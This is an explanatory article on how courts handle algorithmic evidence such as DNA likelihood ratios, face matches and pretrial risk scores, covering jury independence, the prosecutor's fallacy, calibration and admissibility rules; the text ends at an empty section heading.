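# Algorithmic outputs as evidence in court: how judges and juries can use them without handing over the decision

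## What judges and juries decide, and what machines supply

An algorithmic output is a number, label, match, recommendation or piece of text that a computer system produces and someone offers to a court. Courts in the United States, England and elsewhere receive many of them. Laboratories run software on mixed DNA samples, police compare camera stills with databases of faces, and pretrial agencies score defendants on their chance of missing a court date. The law gives people the job of deciding questions such as whether a man committed a robbery or whether a defendant should wait for trial at home. The practical problem is how they can use what a machine does well and still make the decision themselves.

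### Who decides what

In a criminal trial with a jury, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides the facts and the verdict. If the jury convicts, the judge usually passes sentence. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024) gives judges in England and Wales model wording for explaining this to jurors. Jurors must accept the judge's account of the law, but they alone decide which evidence is reliable and what it proves. They need to resolve only the disputed points on which the verdict depends. They may draw sensible conclusions from the evidence but must not guess. To convict, they must be sure of guilt, which the Judicial College treats as equivalent to having no reasonable doubt.

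Many decisions involve no jury. Judges set bail and choose sentences, parole boards decide which prisoners to release, and in some trials a judge or a bench of magistrates also decides the facts. Whoever decides the facts, whether a jury, a judge or magistrates, is called the "fact-finder". DNA and face matches mostly go to the fact-finder at trial, while scores that predict future conduct mostly go to a judge or parole board before or after trial.

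Lawyers distinguish the admissibility of evidence (whether the fact-finder may hear it), its weight (how much it counts for), and its sufficiency (whether the whole case is strong enough). Suppose software has matched a blurred still from a shop's camera to the passport photograph of a defendant charged with burglary. The judge decides whether the jurors may hear about the match. If they hear about it, the jurors decide how far it should move them, given the blur and testimony from the defendant's sister that the defendant was in another city that night. The judge also decides whether all the evidence together could lawfully support a conviction, and stops the case if it could not. Otherwise, the jurors decide whether the evidence convinces them.

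The distinction between admissibility and weight matters in practice. *Expert Evidence*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes a 2008 speeding case in which the defence expert had not recently handled the type of speed detector at issue and had not taken the approved courses that the prosecution's expert had taken. The High Court treated both facts as reasons to give his evidence less weight, not to exclude it. The Crown Prosecution Service expects courts to exclude expert evidence only rarely under the common-law tests. Juries therefore have to weigh many doubts about methods they may never have encountered before.

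### What makes a jury independent

A criminal jury normally returns a general verdict, "guilty" or "not guilty", and gives no reasons. No official can ask jurors to justify an acquittal, and a conviction doesn't show whether the decisive evidence was a witness's testimony, a fingerprint or a software output.

A judge also may never direct a jury to convict. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held this in *Wang* (2005), and the U.S. Supreme Court stated the same rule in *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993). The Court of Appeal's decision in *Caley-Knowles* (2006) shows how seriously English courts take the rule. It concerned two men whom juries had convicted on a judge's order. One had admitted in court that he punched a former colleague on a train, and his only answer to the charge was a grievance over losing his job. The other had damaged the roof of a town hall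 as a protest. In each trial the judge directed the jurors to convict and said the responsibility was his, and one juror gave the verdict for all without the jury retiring to consider it. The Court of Appeal agreed that neither man had any defence in law, but it quashed both convictions.

The court contrasted an earlier case, *Kelleher*, about a man who had decapitated a statue of Margaret Thatcher. That judge had also told the jury that only one verdict was possible, but the jurors retired, deliberated and returned their own verdict, and the conviction stood. The jury must therefore make a decision even when the answer is obvious, though it can still do so under heavy pressure. Much of the worry about algorithmic outputs concerns situations between these two cases, where jurors do retire and deliberate but a machine's output has in effect given them the answer.

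English judges are supposed to be careful about hinting at their own view of the facts. Jurors are free to disagree with any view the judge seems to hold, and the Judicial College reports that appeal judges have criticised the phrase "you may think" because it implies that the jury should think so. Courts have similar reason to be careful about showing jurors a screen that reads "match".

An expert can no more bind the jury than the judge can. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Legal obligations* (2024), a guide for expert witnesses in England and Wales, describes the expert's duty as supplying the scientific criteria with which the judge or jury can test the conclusions and form an independent judgment. That wording goes back to *Davie v Edinburgh Magistrates*, a 1953 Scottish case in which one side argued that the court had to accept its expert's conclusions because no rival expert had contradicted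 them. The court rejected that argument. A fact-finder may therefore reject even unchallenged expert opinion, within limits. The case note *Regina v Fitzpatrick (Gerald)* summarises a 1999 ruling that jurors should know they are not "necessarily" bound by expert opinion, which leaves room for cases where nothing in the evidence would justify departing from it.

### How close an expert may come to the verdict

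The ultimate issue is the question the fact-finder must answer to decide the case. Common-law courts once barred witnesses from giving their conclusions on it, for fear that a witness would take over the jury's job. American and English law have largely abandoned that ban.

In U.S. federal courts, the change came through Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the 1975 rule allowed opinions on every ultimate issue, and Rule 704(b) later restored one prohibition, which bars experts in criminal cases from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defence. Diaz had driven across the border with methamphetamine in her car and said she did not know it was there. A federal agent testified that most drug couriers know what they are carrying. SCOTUSblog's *Diaz v. United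 States* reports that the court held, by six votes to three, that testimony about "most people" in a group is not an opinion about the defendant, so the rule did not bar it.

*Diaz* concerned a human witness and a mental state, but the testimony had the same form as a risk score. Both describe a group and are offered in a case about one person who seems to belong to it. *Diaz* suggests that a ban on naming the defendant achieves little against such evidence, since listeners can apply the group claim to the defendant themselves.

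England reached a similar position in *Stockwell* (1993), a robbery case in which identity was the only issue. The prosecution called a "facial mapping" expert who thought the defendant was the man in the security photographs, and the Court of Appeal allowed the evidence. The textbook chapter *Evidence of Opinion* quotes the Lord Chief Justice's view that the old prohibition had become more form than substance. As a safeguard in its place, judges direct jurors that the expert's opinion does not bind them. Oxford University Press's teaching summary *Criminal and civil cases* still lists the ultimate issue rule as a common-law principle, but adds that courts often ignore it.

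An appeal court can overturn a conviction if the judge did not direct the jury properly. In *Drawing the line*, Harwood describes the case of David Sellu, a surgeon convicted of gross negligence manslaughter. Expert witnesses had said explicitly whether his conduct was grossly negligent, and the trial judge had not adequately explained to jurors what that phrase meant in law. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in 2016. Jurors who don't know the legal test have little to apply except the expert's conclusion.

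### The outputs that courts receive

Algorithmic outputs differ in how near they come to the decision itself. Five types cover most of what courts see:

- A forensic match links a trace to a person or an object. Probabilistic genotyping, software that assesses a mixed or degraded DNA sample, is an example.
- Event detection classifies something that a sensor has picked up. ShotSpotter, for instance, combines street microphones, software and human reviewers to identify gunfire and estimate where it came from.
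- A risk score is a number or category that estimates how often people with similar recorded traits go on to do something, such as miss a court date. COMPAS, a commercial product in use in American courts, produces such scores.
- A recommendation names a course of action. In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing instrument that recommends some offenders for alternatives to prison.
- An opinion from a general AI model is free text on whatever question someone typed. An accountant who asks a chatbot to check a damages calculation, and puts the answer in an expert report, has brought one to court.

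Some of these tools are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment and judges, found that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which many American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

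Their review represents a risk tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts about a person, such as age, charges and criminal history. It represents a judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant information that the tool never receives, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as a defendant's manner, the judge's tiredness, or any vivid detail that predicts little. *U* helps the judge predict and *ε* interferes, but the two can be hard to tell apart from the bench, where remorse and demeanour look much alike. The decision also involves more than prediction, since a sentence may depend on deterrence and on what the offender deserves.

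A label such as "high risk" can already include part of that further step. A risk model produces a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as "high risk". Lowering the threshold flags more people who would not have offended, while raising it misses more who will. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative, meaning that it depends on values as well as data. A judge who sees only the label is therefore relying on a value judgment that someone else made.

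### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Following an accurate machine is not automation bias. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes people who use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking carefully themselves. The definition covers errors of commission, such as a juror accepting a face match despite solid proof that the defendant was abroad, and errors of omission, such as a bail judge overlooking a threat in the police report because the risk tool raised no flag.

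The idea of automation bias predates present-day AI. It came from research on aircraft crews working with automated aids, and researchers later documented it among doctors using diagnostic software. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and tied the bias to attention as well as faulty judgment. They found it in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare and were more hopeful. They listed three measures that reduce the bias: training users, stressing their accountability, and giving them information instead of a recommendation. They also listed workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that influence it. Both reviews can be right,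 since training may reduce the bias without preventing it. The disagreement is still a concern for courts, because judges usually rely on instructions when evidence might mislead a jury.

Expertise only partly protects people from relying too much on a machine's suggestions. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Even the very experienced readers did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The review also raises the possibility that fluent, assured prose from generative models makes this bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested that directly.

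Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also point out that proving that someone relied too much on a machine requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Often nobody knows that, a difficulty any court would recognise.

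Anchoring is a different effect, in which a number pulls a later estimate toward it, even when the number should be ignored. A judge who has just read "8 out of 10" may set a higher bail than one who has read "3", without trusting the tool or even thinking about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list anchoring among the biases that experiments have found in both jurors and professional judges. Because anchoring does not depend on trust in the tool, telling people that the tool makes mistakes may do little to reduce it.

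Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-reliance. People reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgment, often after seeing it make a mistake. Judges often override risk tools, meaning that they depart from the tool's recommendation, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges over-rely on them. That evidence comes mostly from American judges using risk scores, so it is weak evidence about how jurors treat a DNA match. An override also does not prove aversion, because the judge may have had information that the tool lacked.

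### Four ways an output can become the verdict

A fact-finder can hand over the decision without realizing it by misreading the output. DNA software typically produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A juror who hears "one million" and takes it for the odds of guilt is treating the laboratory's figure as if it accounted for all the evidence in the case, including any alibi.

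A court needs to be able to test an algorithm's output as well as understand it. An expert can fulfil the duty to supply criteria only if those criteria exist and the expert can disclose them. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, publishes little about how the product works, and researchers have had to reconstruct its method from outside. A judge given a COMPAS score can accept it or ignore it, but has no good basis for giving it partial weight.

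Judges also have an incentive to protect themselves by following any score that points towards detention. If a judge releases a defendant whom the tool rated high-risk and the defendant hurts someone, the mistake is public, and the file shows that the judge went against a warning. If the judge detains a person who would have done nothing, no one will find out, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem and treat it as a nuisance in their data. Jurors have less cause to fear blame, because they give no reasons and return to private life.

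Finally, a rule can bind the fact-finder to the output. The Judicial College notes that judges must sometimes tell jurors that, once they find certain facts proved, an issue follows as a matter of law. If the fact is a machine's reading, the reading settles the issue. Drink-driving limits come close to this because the offence is exceeding a set level of alcohol, so magistrates who accept the device's figure have little left to decide. Such a rule is at least public, and a legislature can repeal it, whereas a juror's misreading of an output stays hidden inside a general verdict.

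## Working out what the number means

The likelihood ratio that a DNA expert reports measures the strength of one piece of evidence, while the odds of guilt depend on the whole case. To get from the ratio to the odds, someone has to assume how strong the other evidence is, and the laboratory that ran the test usually knows nothing about that evidence.

### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

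Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, connects the two numbers. In its odds form it takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is 0.20/0.80, or odds of 1 to 4. The terms in the formula have these meanings:

- The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before anyone considers the new evidence.
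- The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.
- The posterior odds are the odds of the hypothesis once the new evidence is in. Dividing them by themselves plus one turns them back into a probability.

Suppose police run a crime-scene profile through a DNA database, and it matches a man with no other known link to the crime. Someone who knows the case puts the prior odds that he left the sample at 1 to 1,000. One unrelated person in 10,000 has this profile. A match was certain if he left the sample and had a 1 in 10,000 chance if an unrelated person did, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.0001, or 10,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

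Anyone who read the ratio as the odds would have put the probability at 99.99% instead of 91%. Whether 91% could ever be enough to convict is a legal question. Now suppose the man who matches was already a likely suspect because of other evidence, with prior odds of 2 to 1. The laboratory's result is the same, but the posterior odds are 20,000 to 1.

The hypothesis in this example is only that the DNA came from the man. He could be its source and have nothing to do with the crime. The Royal Society's *Forensic DNA analysis* (2025), a primer for judges, describes how a person's DNA can reach a gun they never touched, by way of someone else's hands.

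### When the laboratory may be wrong

So far the calculation assumes that the laboratory made no mistake. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, worked out what happens without that assumption. A laboratory may report a match between two different people because they happen to share a profile. It may also do so because someone switched two tubes, contaminated a sample or misread a result. Both possibilities belong in the bottom half of the likelihood ratio:

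likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

RMP is the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person shares the profile. FPP is the false positive probability, the chance that the laboratory reports a match between samples that do not match. The numerator is 1 on the assumption that the laboratory never misses a true match.

Even a small false positive rate can greatly weaken the evidence. In the database case, adding a rate of 1 in 1,000 raises the bottom half of the ratio from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, so the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 909. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 then give posterior odds of 0.909, or a probability of about 48%, down from about 91%.

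The formula also implies a ceiling. However rare the profile, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false positive probability, so a laboratory that wrongly declares a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people can never supply a ratio above 1,000. Thompson and colleagues calculated the effect for a profile that only one person in a billion has, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000:

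| Chance of a false positive | Posterior odds | Probability that the suspect is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

If the prior odds are 2 to 1, the posterior odds are still 200 to 1 at even the highest of these error rates. Laboratory error therefore matters most when there is little other evidence, as in cases that begin with a database search.

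People can misread the error rate too. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match for 1% of people who did not leave the sample, someone may conclude that any match it reports is 99% likely to be real. Thompson and colleagues call this the false positive fallacy. If police test 1,001 men, one of whom left the sample, they can expect one true match and about ten false ones, so each match has only about a 9% chance of being real. The University of Washington's *Summer Institute in Statistical Genetics* compares this to medical screening, where the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is.

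False matches have sent people to prison. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The prosecution relied on the child's identification, a hair comparison and a DNA match. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the rapist's, and the mixture happened to resemble Durham's profile. Durham was sentenced to 3,000 years, but later tests excluded him and he left prison in 1997. In Australia, a DNA error in Farah Jama's case came to light only weeks before his appeal was due. *Dealing with DNA Evidence in the Courtroom* attributes the discovery to one diligent prosecutor and quotes a barrister's complaint that the system had not found it.

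Nobody has a good figure for how often this happens. Thompson and colleagues cited estimates of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but these are more than twenty years old, and the rate would vary with the laboratory and the sample. Proficiency tests are of limited help because the analysts usually knew they were being tested and the samples could be easier than real ones. One study estimated that testing 150 American laboratories blind, twice a year, would cost between $450,000 and about $3 million annually, and its directors recommended waiting. Courts often refused to admit a DNA match without a sound random match probability, but as of 2003 no court had rejected one for lack of a sound error rate.

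A repeat test can lower the risk. If two tests each have a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive, the chance that both give one is 1 in 10,000, but only if the tests are independent. A second analyst who made the same mistake about Durham's sample would have got the same match. Database searches also reduce some risks. Laboratories usually process the stored profile and the crime sample at different times, so they are unlikely to switch the two.

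Statisticians have disagreed about whether a database search weakens a match as evidence. The U.S. National Research Council argued in reports in 1992 and 1996 that it does, because comparing thousands of profiles creates more opportunities for coincidence. David Balding and Peter Donnelly replied that a search can make the match slightly stronger evidence, because it rules out everyone in the database who did not match. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003) argues that the conflict disappears when people look at the posterior odds instead of the likelihood ratio. That seems the right advice for a court, because a man whom the police found only through a database starts with low prior odds, which the match has to overcome.

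### The prosecutor's fallacy

The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* separates two questions that are easy to confuse: how probable a match is if the defendant is innocent, and how probable it is that the defendant is innocent given a match. The prosecutor's fallacy is to present the answer to the first question as the answer to the second.

The English Court of Appeal dealt with the prosecutor's fallacy in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, decided in 1996 and reported in 1997. If one man in a million shares a DNA profile, the court reckoned, about 26 men in the United Kingdom would match it. If there were no other evidence, the defendant would be one of 26 equally plausible men, and the chance that he left the stain would be about 4%. A careless prosecutor might confuse the one in a million chance that an innocent man would match with the chance that the defendant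 is innocent.

Lord Justice Phillips then considered the other evidence. If the defendant had a convincing alibi at the other end of England, his guilt would be highly improbable despite the match. If he was near the scene, it would seem "almost incredible" that another of the 26 had been there too, and a fairly slight further link might satisfy a jury of his guilt. In Bayes' theorem, facts like these determine the prior odds.

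The court also suggested that a judge might tell jurors that, if they accept the scientific evidence, perhaps four or five men in the area could have left the stain and the defendant is one of them. The jurors must then decide, on all the evidence, whether they are sure that he left it. This direction uses the match to narrow the possible sources as far as it can and leaves the rest of the decision to the jurors. Its weakness is that accepting the scientific evidence includes accepting that the laboratory made no error, and the suggested wording doesn't help jurors judge whether it did.

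Judges can commit the fallacy too. A 2002 appeal in New South Wales concerned whether some bones belonged to the defendant's wife. As LEAP Legal Software summarises the case, the DNA profile was 660,000 times more likely to occur in a child of the wife's parents than in a random member of the Australian population. The trial judge told the jury that there was a "660,000 to one chance" that the bones were hers. The appeal court called this a textbook example of the fallacy. It also had to consider whether the judge had used the same reasoning to undermine the defence's identification evidence. If so, the error also harmed the defence's case, because a juror who believes the odds are already 660,000 to one has little reason to listen to a witness who contradicts them.

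Defence lawyers can also commit a fallacy. If one man in 100 has a matching blood type and a city has 500,000 men, 5,000 of them match, and the defence may argue that the odds are 4,999 to 1 against the defendant being the source. That would be correct only if the police had picked him at random from the 5,000. Usually they had some other reason to suspect him, which the argument leaves out.

Jurors need not do these calculations themselves. In the rape trial of Denis Adams, who is not the Adams of the 1996 decision with Doheny, the prosecution's DNA expert gave a match probability of 1 in 200 million. All the other evidence favoured the defence. As the Open University describes it, the victim had put her attacker's age at 20 to 25, while Adams was 37 and had an alibi, and she did not pick him out in a line-up. A defence expert invited the jurors to put a number on every piece of evidence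 and multiply the numbers together. This can work on paper, because evidence for the defence has a likelihood ratio below 1 and so lowers the odds. The Court of Appeal was deeply sceptical, and in *Regina v Adams* (1996) it asked how twelve jurors with different views of each witness were supposed to combine them in one formula. Thompson and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show how the evidence fits together, but take no position on whether to teach it to juries. Lawyers and judges can still use it to check what an expert or a barrister is about to tell the jury.

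### The hidden prior in a paternity percentage

Some experts do the multiplication for the court and report only the result. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Spann* (1993) shows what can go wrong. The state charged Joseph Spann, a corrections officer at a county jail, with having sex with a detained woman, who had conceived while in custody. Consent was no defence, so if Spann was the father, he was guilty. An expert who had tested blood and tissue samples testified that the probability of paternity was 96.55%. The prosecutor told jurors that guilt was proved to a "mathematical certainty".

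The expert started with a likelihood ratio of 28. To turn it into a percentage she needed prior odds, and she used 1 to 1, meaning a 50% chance that Spann was the father before any testing. That gives posterior odds of 28 to 1, which is a probability of 28/29, or 96.55%. She had no evidence for the 50% and described it as "neutral" because it favoured neither side. Spann's lawyer pointed out that her answer would have been the same if Spann had been out of the country when the child was conceived, and the court agreed.

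The figure changes a good deal with the prior:

| Probability of paternity before the tests | Probability after a likelihood ratio of 28 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.6% |

Spann's jurors had heard about the 50% assumption during cross-examination, but nobody had told them what to do if they disagreed with it. They could not have guessed that a prior of 25% would still give a probability of about 90%, or that a prior of 1% would give 22%. The court held that the testimony was more likely to mislead than to help, and that Spann's conviction could not stand. It said that in future, jurors should form their own estimate from the other evidence, and the expert should show them the results for a range of priors, such as 10% to 90%. The Supreme Court of Oregon had already adopted a similar rule in *Plemel v. Walter* (1987).

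The lower appeal court had reached the same outcome with a worse argument. It thought the formula assumed that Spann had had sex with the woman, which the state had to prove. The Supreme Court of New Jersey explained that a 50% prior assumes only a substantial chance that he had. The court did not decide whether Bayes' theorem belongs in criminal trials. A 60% chance ordinarily means that something happens six times in ten, and the judges wondered what it could mean as a measure of one jury's belief about one event. They left that question to trial courts.

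Laboratories commonly used the 50% prior in paternity testing. In a New York family court decision reproduced on FindLaw, the laboratory assigned the same figure without knowing any of the non-genetic evidence. In *Cole v. Cole*, a 1985 North Carolina case, there was strong evidence that the man was infertile. The court observed that a calculation that ignored this evidence would probably greatly overstate the chance that he was the father.

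England's guide for expert witnesses, *Legal obligations*, cites the *Doheny* decision for the rule that a witness must not take over the jury's role. An expert who reports a posterior probability comes close to doing so, even in a modest tone, because calculating one requires taking a view of the rest of the case. The expert can avoid this problem by reporting the likelihood ratio instead.

### What a likelihood ratio assumes

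A ratio also depends on choices, including the choice of rival hypothesis. The Forensic Science Regulator, in *The use of allele frequency databases to assign a likelihood ratio* (2026), explains that for a clean sample from one person, the ratio is 1 divided by the match probability if the rival source is an unrelated stranger. Scientists in England and Wales may assume that the rival source is a stranger when the defendant offers no account. If he says his brother left the DNA, the ratio drops, because brothers share much of their DNA. For a full profile, the ratio normally stays above one billion even if the rival source is a cousin or an uncle, but not if it is a sibling, parent or child.

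Analysts have to make more choices with mixed samples, starting with how many people contributed. The Royal Society warns that different programs can give different ratios for the same complex profile and the same pair of hypotheses, because they use different statistical models and different parts of the data. Some programs rely on simulation, so their results vary slightly from run to run, but not enough to matter. With a good profile, the choice of program makes no practical difference, because every program returns a ratio above a billion and British laboratories report nothing higher than a billion. The possibility of laboratory error limits how much weight any ratio can carry, so a court loses little by not knowing whether the calculated figure was a billion or a trillion.

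Face and voice software compares two images or recordings and returns a similarity score, which a forensic examiner then has to convert into a likelihood ratio. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) describes this extra step. If two images score 0.8, the examiner collects many other pairs already known to show the same person or different people, and looks at how often scores near 0.8 occur in each group. If such scores are 50 times as common among pairs showing the same person as among pairs showing different people, the likelihood ratio is 50. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the images show the same person.

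The accuracy of the ratio then depends on which pairs the examiner collects. Pairs of images have to resemble those in the case in lighting, angle and resolution, and pairs of voice recordings in things like background noise, type of phone and language. If the examiner overlooks a relevant condition, the ratio may be too high or too low. Durán and colleagues regard this choice of pairs as the most important judgment left to the human expert. It is probably a better subject for cross-examination than the inner workings of the neural network, since a lawyer can ask in plain words whether the test images looked like the one from the shop's camera.

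### Reading a risk score

A risk score is closer to a posterior probability than to a likelihood ratio, because it already reflects how common reoffending was among the people in the developers' data. This is convenient for a judge, but it means that someone else has chosen the prior probability.

Suppose 1,000 people come before a court and 200 of them will reoffend. A tool labels 60% of those 200 and 25% of the other 800 "high risk". The label therefore goes to 120 people who will reoffend and 200 who won't, so only 37.5% of the 320 people with the label will reoffend. Of the 680 people without it, 80 will reoffend, or about 12%. People with the label are about three times as likely to reoffend as people without it, but most people with the label will not reoffend.

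Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The prior odds of reoffending are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.25, or 2.4, far below the 10,000 in the DNA example. Multiplying the prior odds by 2.4 gives posterior odds of 0.6, which is a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. If the same tool, with the same error rates, were used in a court where only 100 of 1,000 people reoffend, it would flag 60 of them and 225 of the other 900, and the share of flagged people who reoffend would fall to 21%.

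A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide. This one is right about 720 people out of 1,000, but a rule that never flagged anyone would be right about 800. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn in their review of risk assessment that if under 5% of people reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time.

The label also depends on where someone has set the threshold. For the same 1,000 people, three thresholds might work out like this:

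| Threshold | Reoffenders flagged (of 200) | Others flagged (of 800) | Share of flagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 64 | 48% |
| Middle | 120 | 200 | 37.5% |
| Low | 160 | 360 | 31% |

The high threshold gives the most reliable label but misses 140 of the 200 people who will reoffend. The low threshold misses 40 of them but wrongly labels 360 people who will not reoffend.

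Researchers use the AUC, or area under the curve, to compare tools without picking a threshold. The curve plots the share of reoffenders flagged against the share of non-reoffenders flagged at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the chance that the tool gives a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender. The AUC is 0.5 for a tool that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect tool. The tool in the table would have an AUC of about 0.72.

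That would be a good result for a real instrument. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, which found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A review of nine sentencing tools found values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. At 0.64, a tool ranks the wrong person higher in more than a third of such pairs. These tools have some predictive value, but a judge who treats a score as a fact about the defendant is relying on it far too much.

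The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A judge who reads "40% risk" also needs the tool to be calibrated, meaning that about 40 of every 100 people with that score do reoffend. If a tool gave everyone in the example a 20% risk, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people apart. If it reported double each person's true risk, its AUC would not change, but every number a judge read would be wrong. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Courts therefore have little evidence about the property they most need when a tool reports a percentage. How judges interpret labels like "high risk" is a further problem.

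### Counting the same fact twice

A judge reading a risk score usually also has the defendant's criminal record, which most tools have already used to calculate the score. If the judge sees a score of 37.5%, notices three previous convictions and decides the real risk must be higher, the judge has counted those convictions twice.

The effect can be large. Suppose that, in the example above, the convictions double the odds of reoffending and the other facts the tool uses multiply them by 1.2. Together they raise the prior odds from 1 to 4, or 0.25, to 0.6, which is the tool's 37.5%. If a judge doubles the odds again for the same convictions, they rise to 1.2, or about 55%, and the defendant seems more likely than not to reoffend even though the judge has no new information.

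The judge can properly add information that the tool never had, such as a job offer that came through last week or a specific threat against a witness. This requires knowing what went into the score, which is one practical reason to insist on a list of the tool's inputs even when the company keeps its formula secret. Sometimes it will be unclear whether a fact is new. Drug use may not be an input, for example, but if people who use drugs tend to have more arrests, a score that counts arrests already reflects part of the effect. A judge may also give convictions weight for a reason other than prediction, since many sentencing systems treat repeat offenders as more blameworthy. That isn't double counting, as long as the judge keeps the two reasons separate.

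Evidence of identity raises the same problem. Suppose face recognition software picks a man out of a database because he looks like the robber on camera, and an eyewitness then picks him out of a line-up. The line-up adds less than it seems to, because anyone the software selected would look like the robber, and an honest witness might well have chosen him even if he was innocent. Multiplying two likelihood ratios is correct only if the second takes account of the first. For DNA, the Forensic Science Regulator allows laboratories to multiply the ratios for different places on the genome when the alternative is that the DNA came from a stranger, because studies have found no detectable link between those places in the population. It warns that this may not hold when the alternative source is a relative.

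### Questions to ask before using a number

A judge or lawyer can catch most of these mistakes with a few questions to whoever is offering the number:

- What exactly is it a number about? "He is the source of the DNA" is a narrower claim than "he did it", and "arrested again within two years" is not the same as "dangerous".
- Is it a likelihood ratio or a probability? If it is a probability, who chose the prior or the base rate, and what would the answer be with a different one?
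- What is the rival hypothesis, and does it fit what the defence is actually saying?
- How often does the whole process, including the people who handle the samples or images, produce a false positive under conditions like these? If nobody knows, what happens to the result at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 100?
- If there is a label, where is the threshold, who set it, and how many people with that label went on to do what the tool predicts?
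- Has anyone checked the tool's calibration on people like those who come before this court?
- Which facts has the number already used?
- What records can the other side see? Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, asked the UK Ministry of Justice to require reports of known errors, maintenance and update records, transaction logs, and information on whether anyone could intervene in the system or reach it remotely.

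## Deciding whether the output may be heard, and letting the other side test it

Even when a number is sound, a judge has to decide whether the jury may hear it. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern that decision in U.S. federal trials, and many states have copied them. Most of these rules do not apply at bail hearings or sentencing, where judges usually see risk scores. A defendant who objects to a score there has to argue from the Constitution or a local statute, as Eric Loomis did in Wisconsin when he challenged a COMPAS risk score calculated by a secret method.

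### The judge's screening, step by step

Suppose again that software has matched a blurred still from a shop's camera to the passport photograph of a burglary defendant. The prosecutor wants the jury to hear about the match. The judge first decides whether it is relevant. To be relevant, evidence only has to make some fact that matters more or less probable, and the match easily does that.

Reliability is harder. Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, requires a witness with real expertise, and it requires the party calling that witness to persuade the judge that four things are more likely true than not:

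- The testimony will help the jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It applies those principles and methods reliably to the case.

A program can easily meet the third requirement and fail the fourth. Published tests may show that it is excellent at comparing well-lit passport photographs, but the judge also needs test results for dark stills taken from above, and an account of anything the operator did to the still in this case before searching.

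Federal judges assess a method using the factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert* (1993). These factors include whether anyone has tested the method, its error rate, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. New York and some other states keep the older *Frye* test, which depends on whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method.

Judges have sometimes skipped this work. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had treated the requirements of Rule 702 as questions of how much weight to give the evidence, which left them to the jury. A 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" standard into the rule's text to stop this.

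An expert also gives the lawyers someone to cross-examine. Cross-examination takes preparation, so the other side needs notice of the evidence early enough to find its own expert. Under Rule 403, the judge can also exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. A screen showing "99% match" is a good candidate for exclusion, or at least editing, because jurors will probably mistake a similarity score for a probability.

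### Output that arrives without an expert

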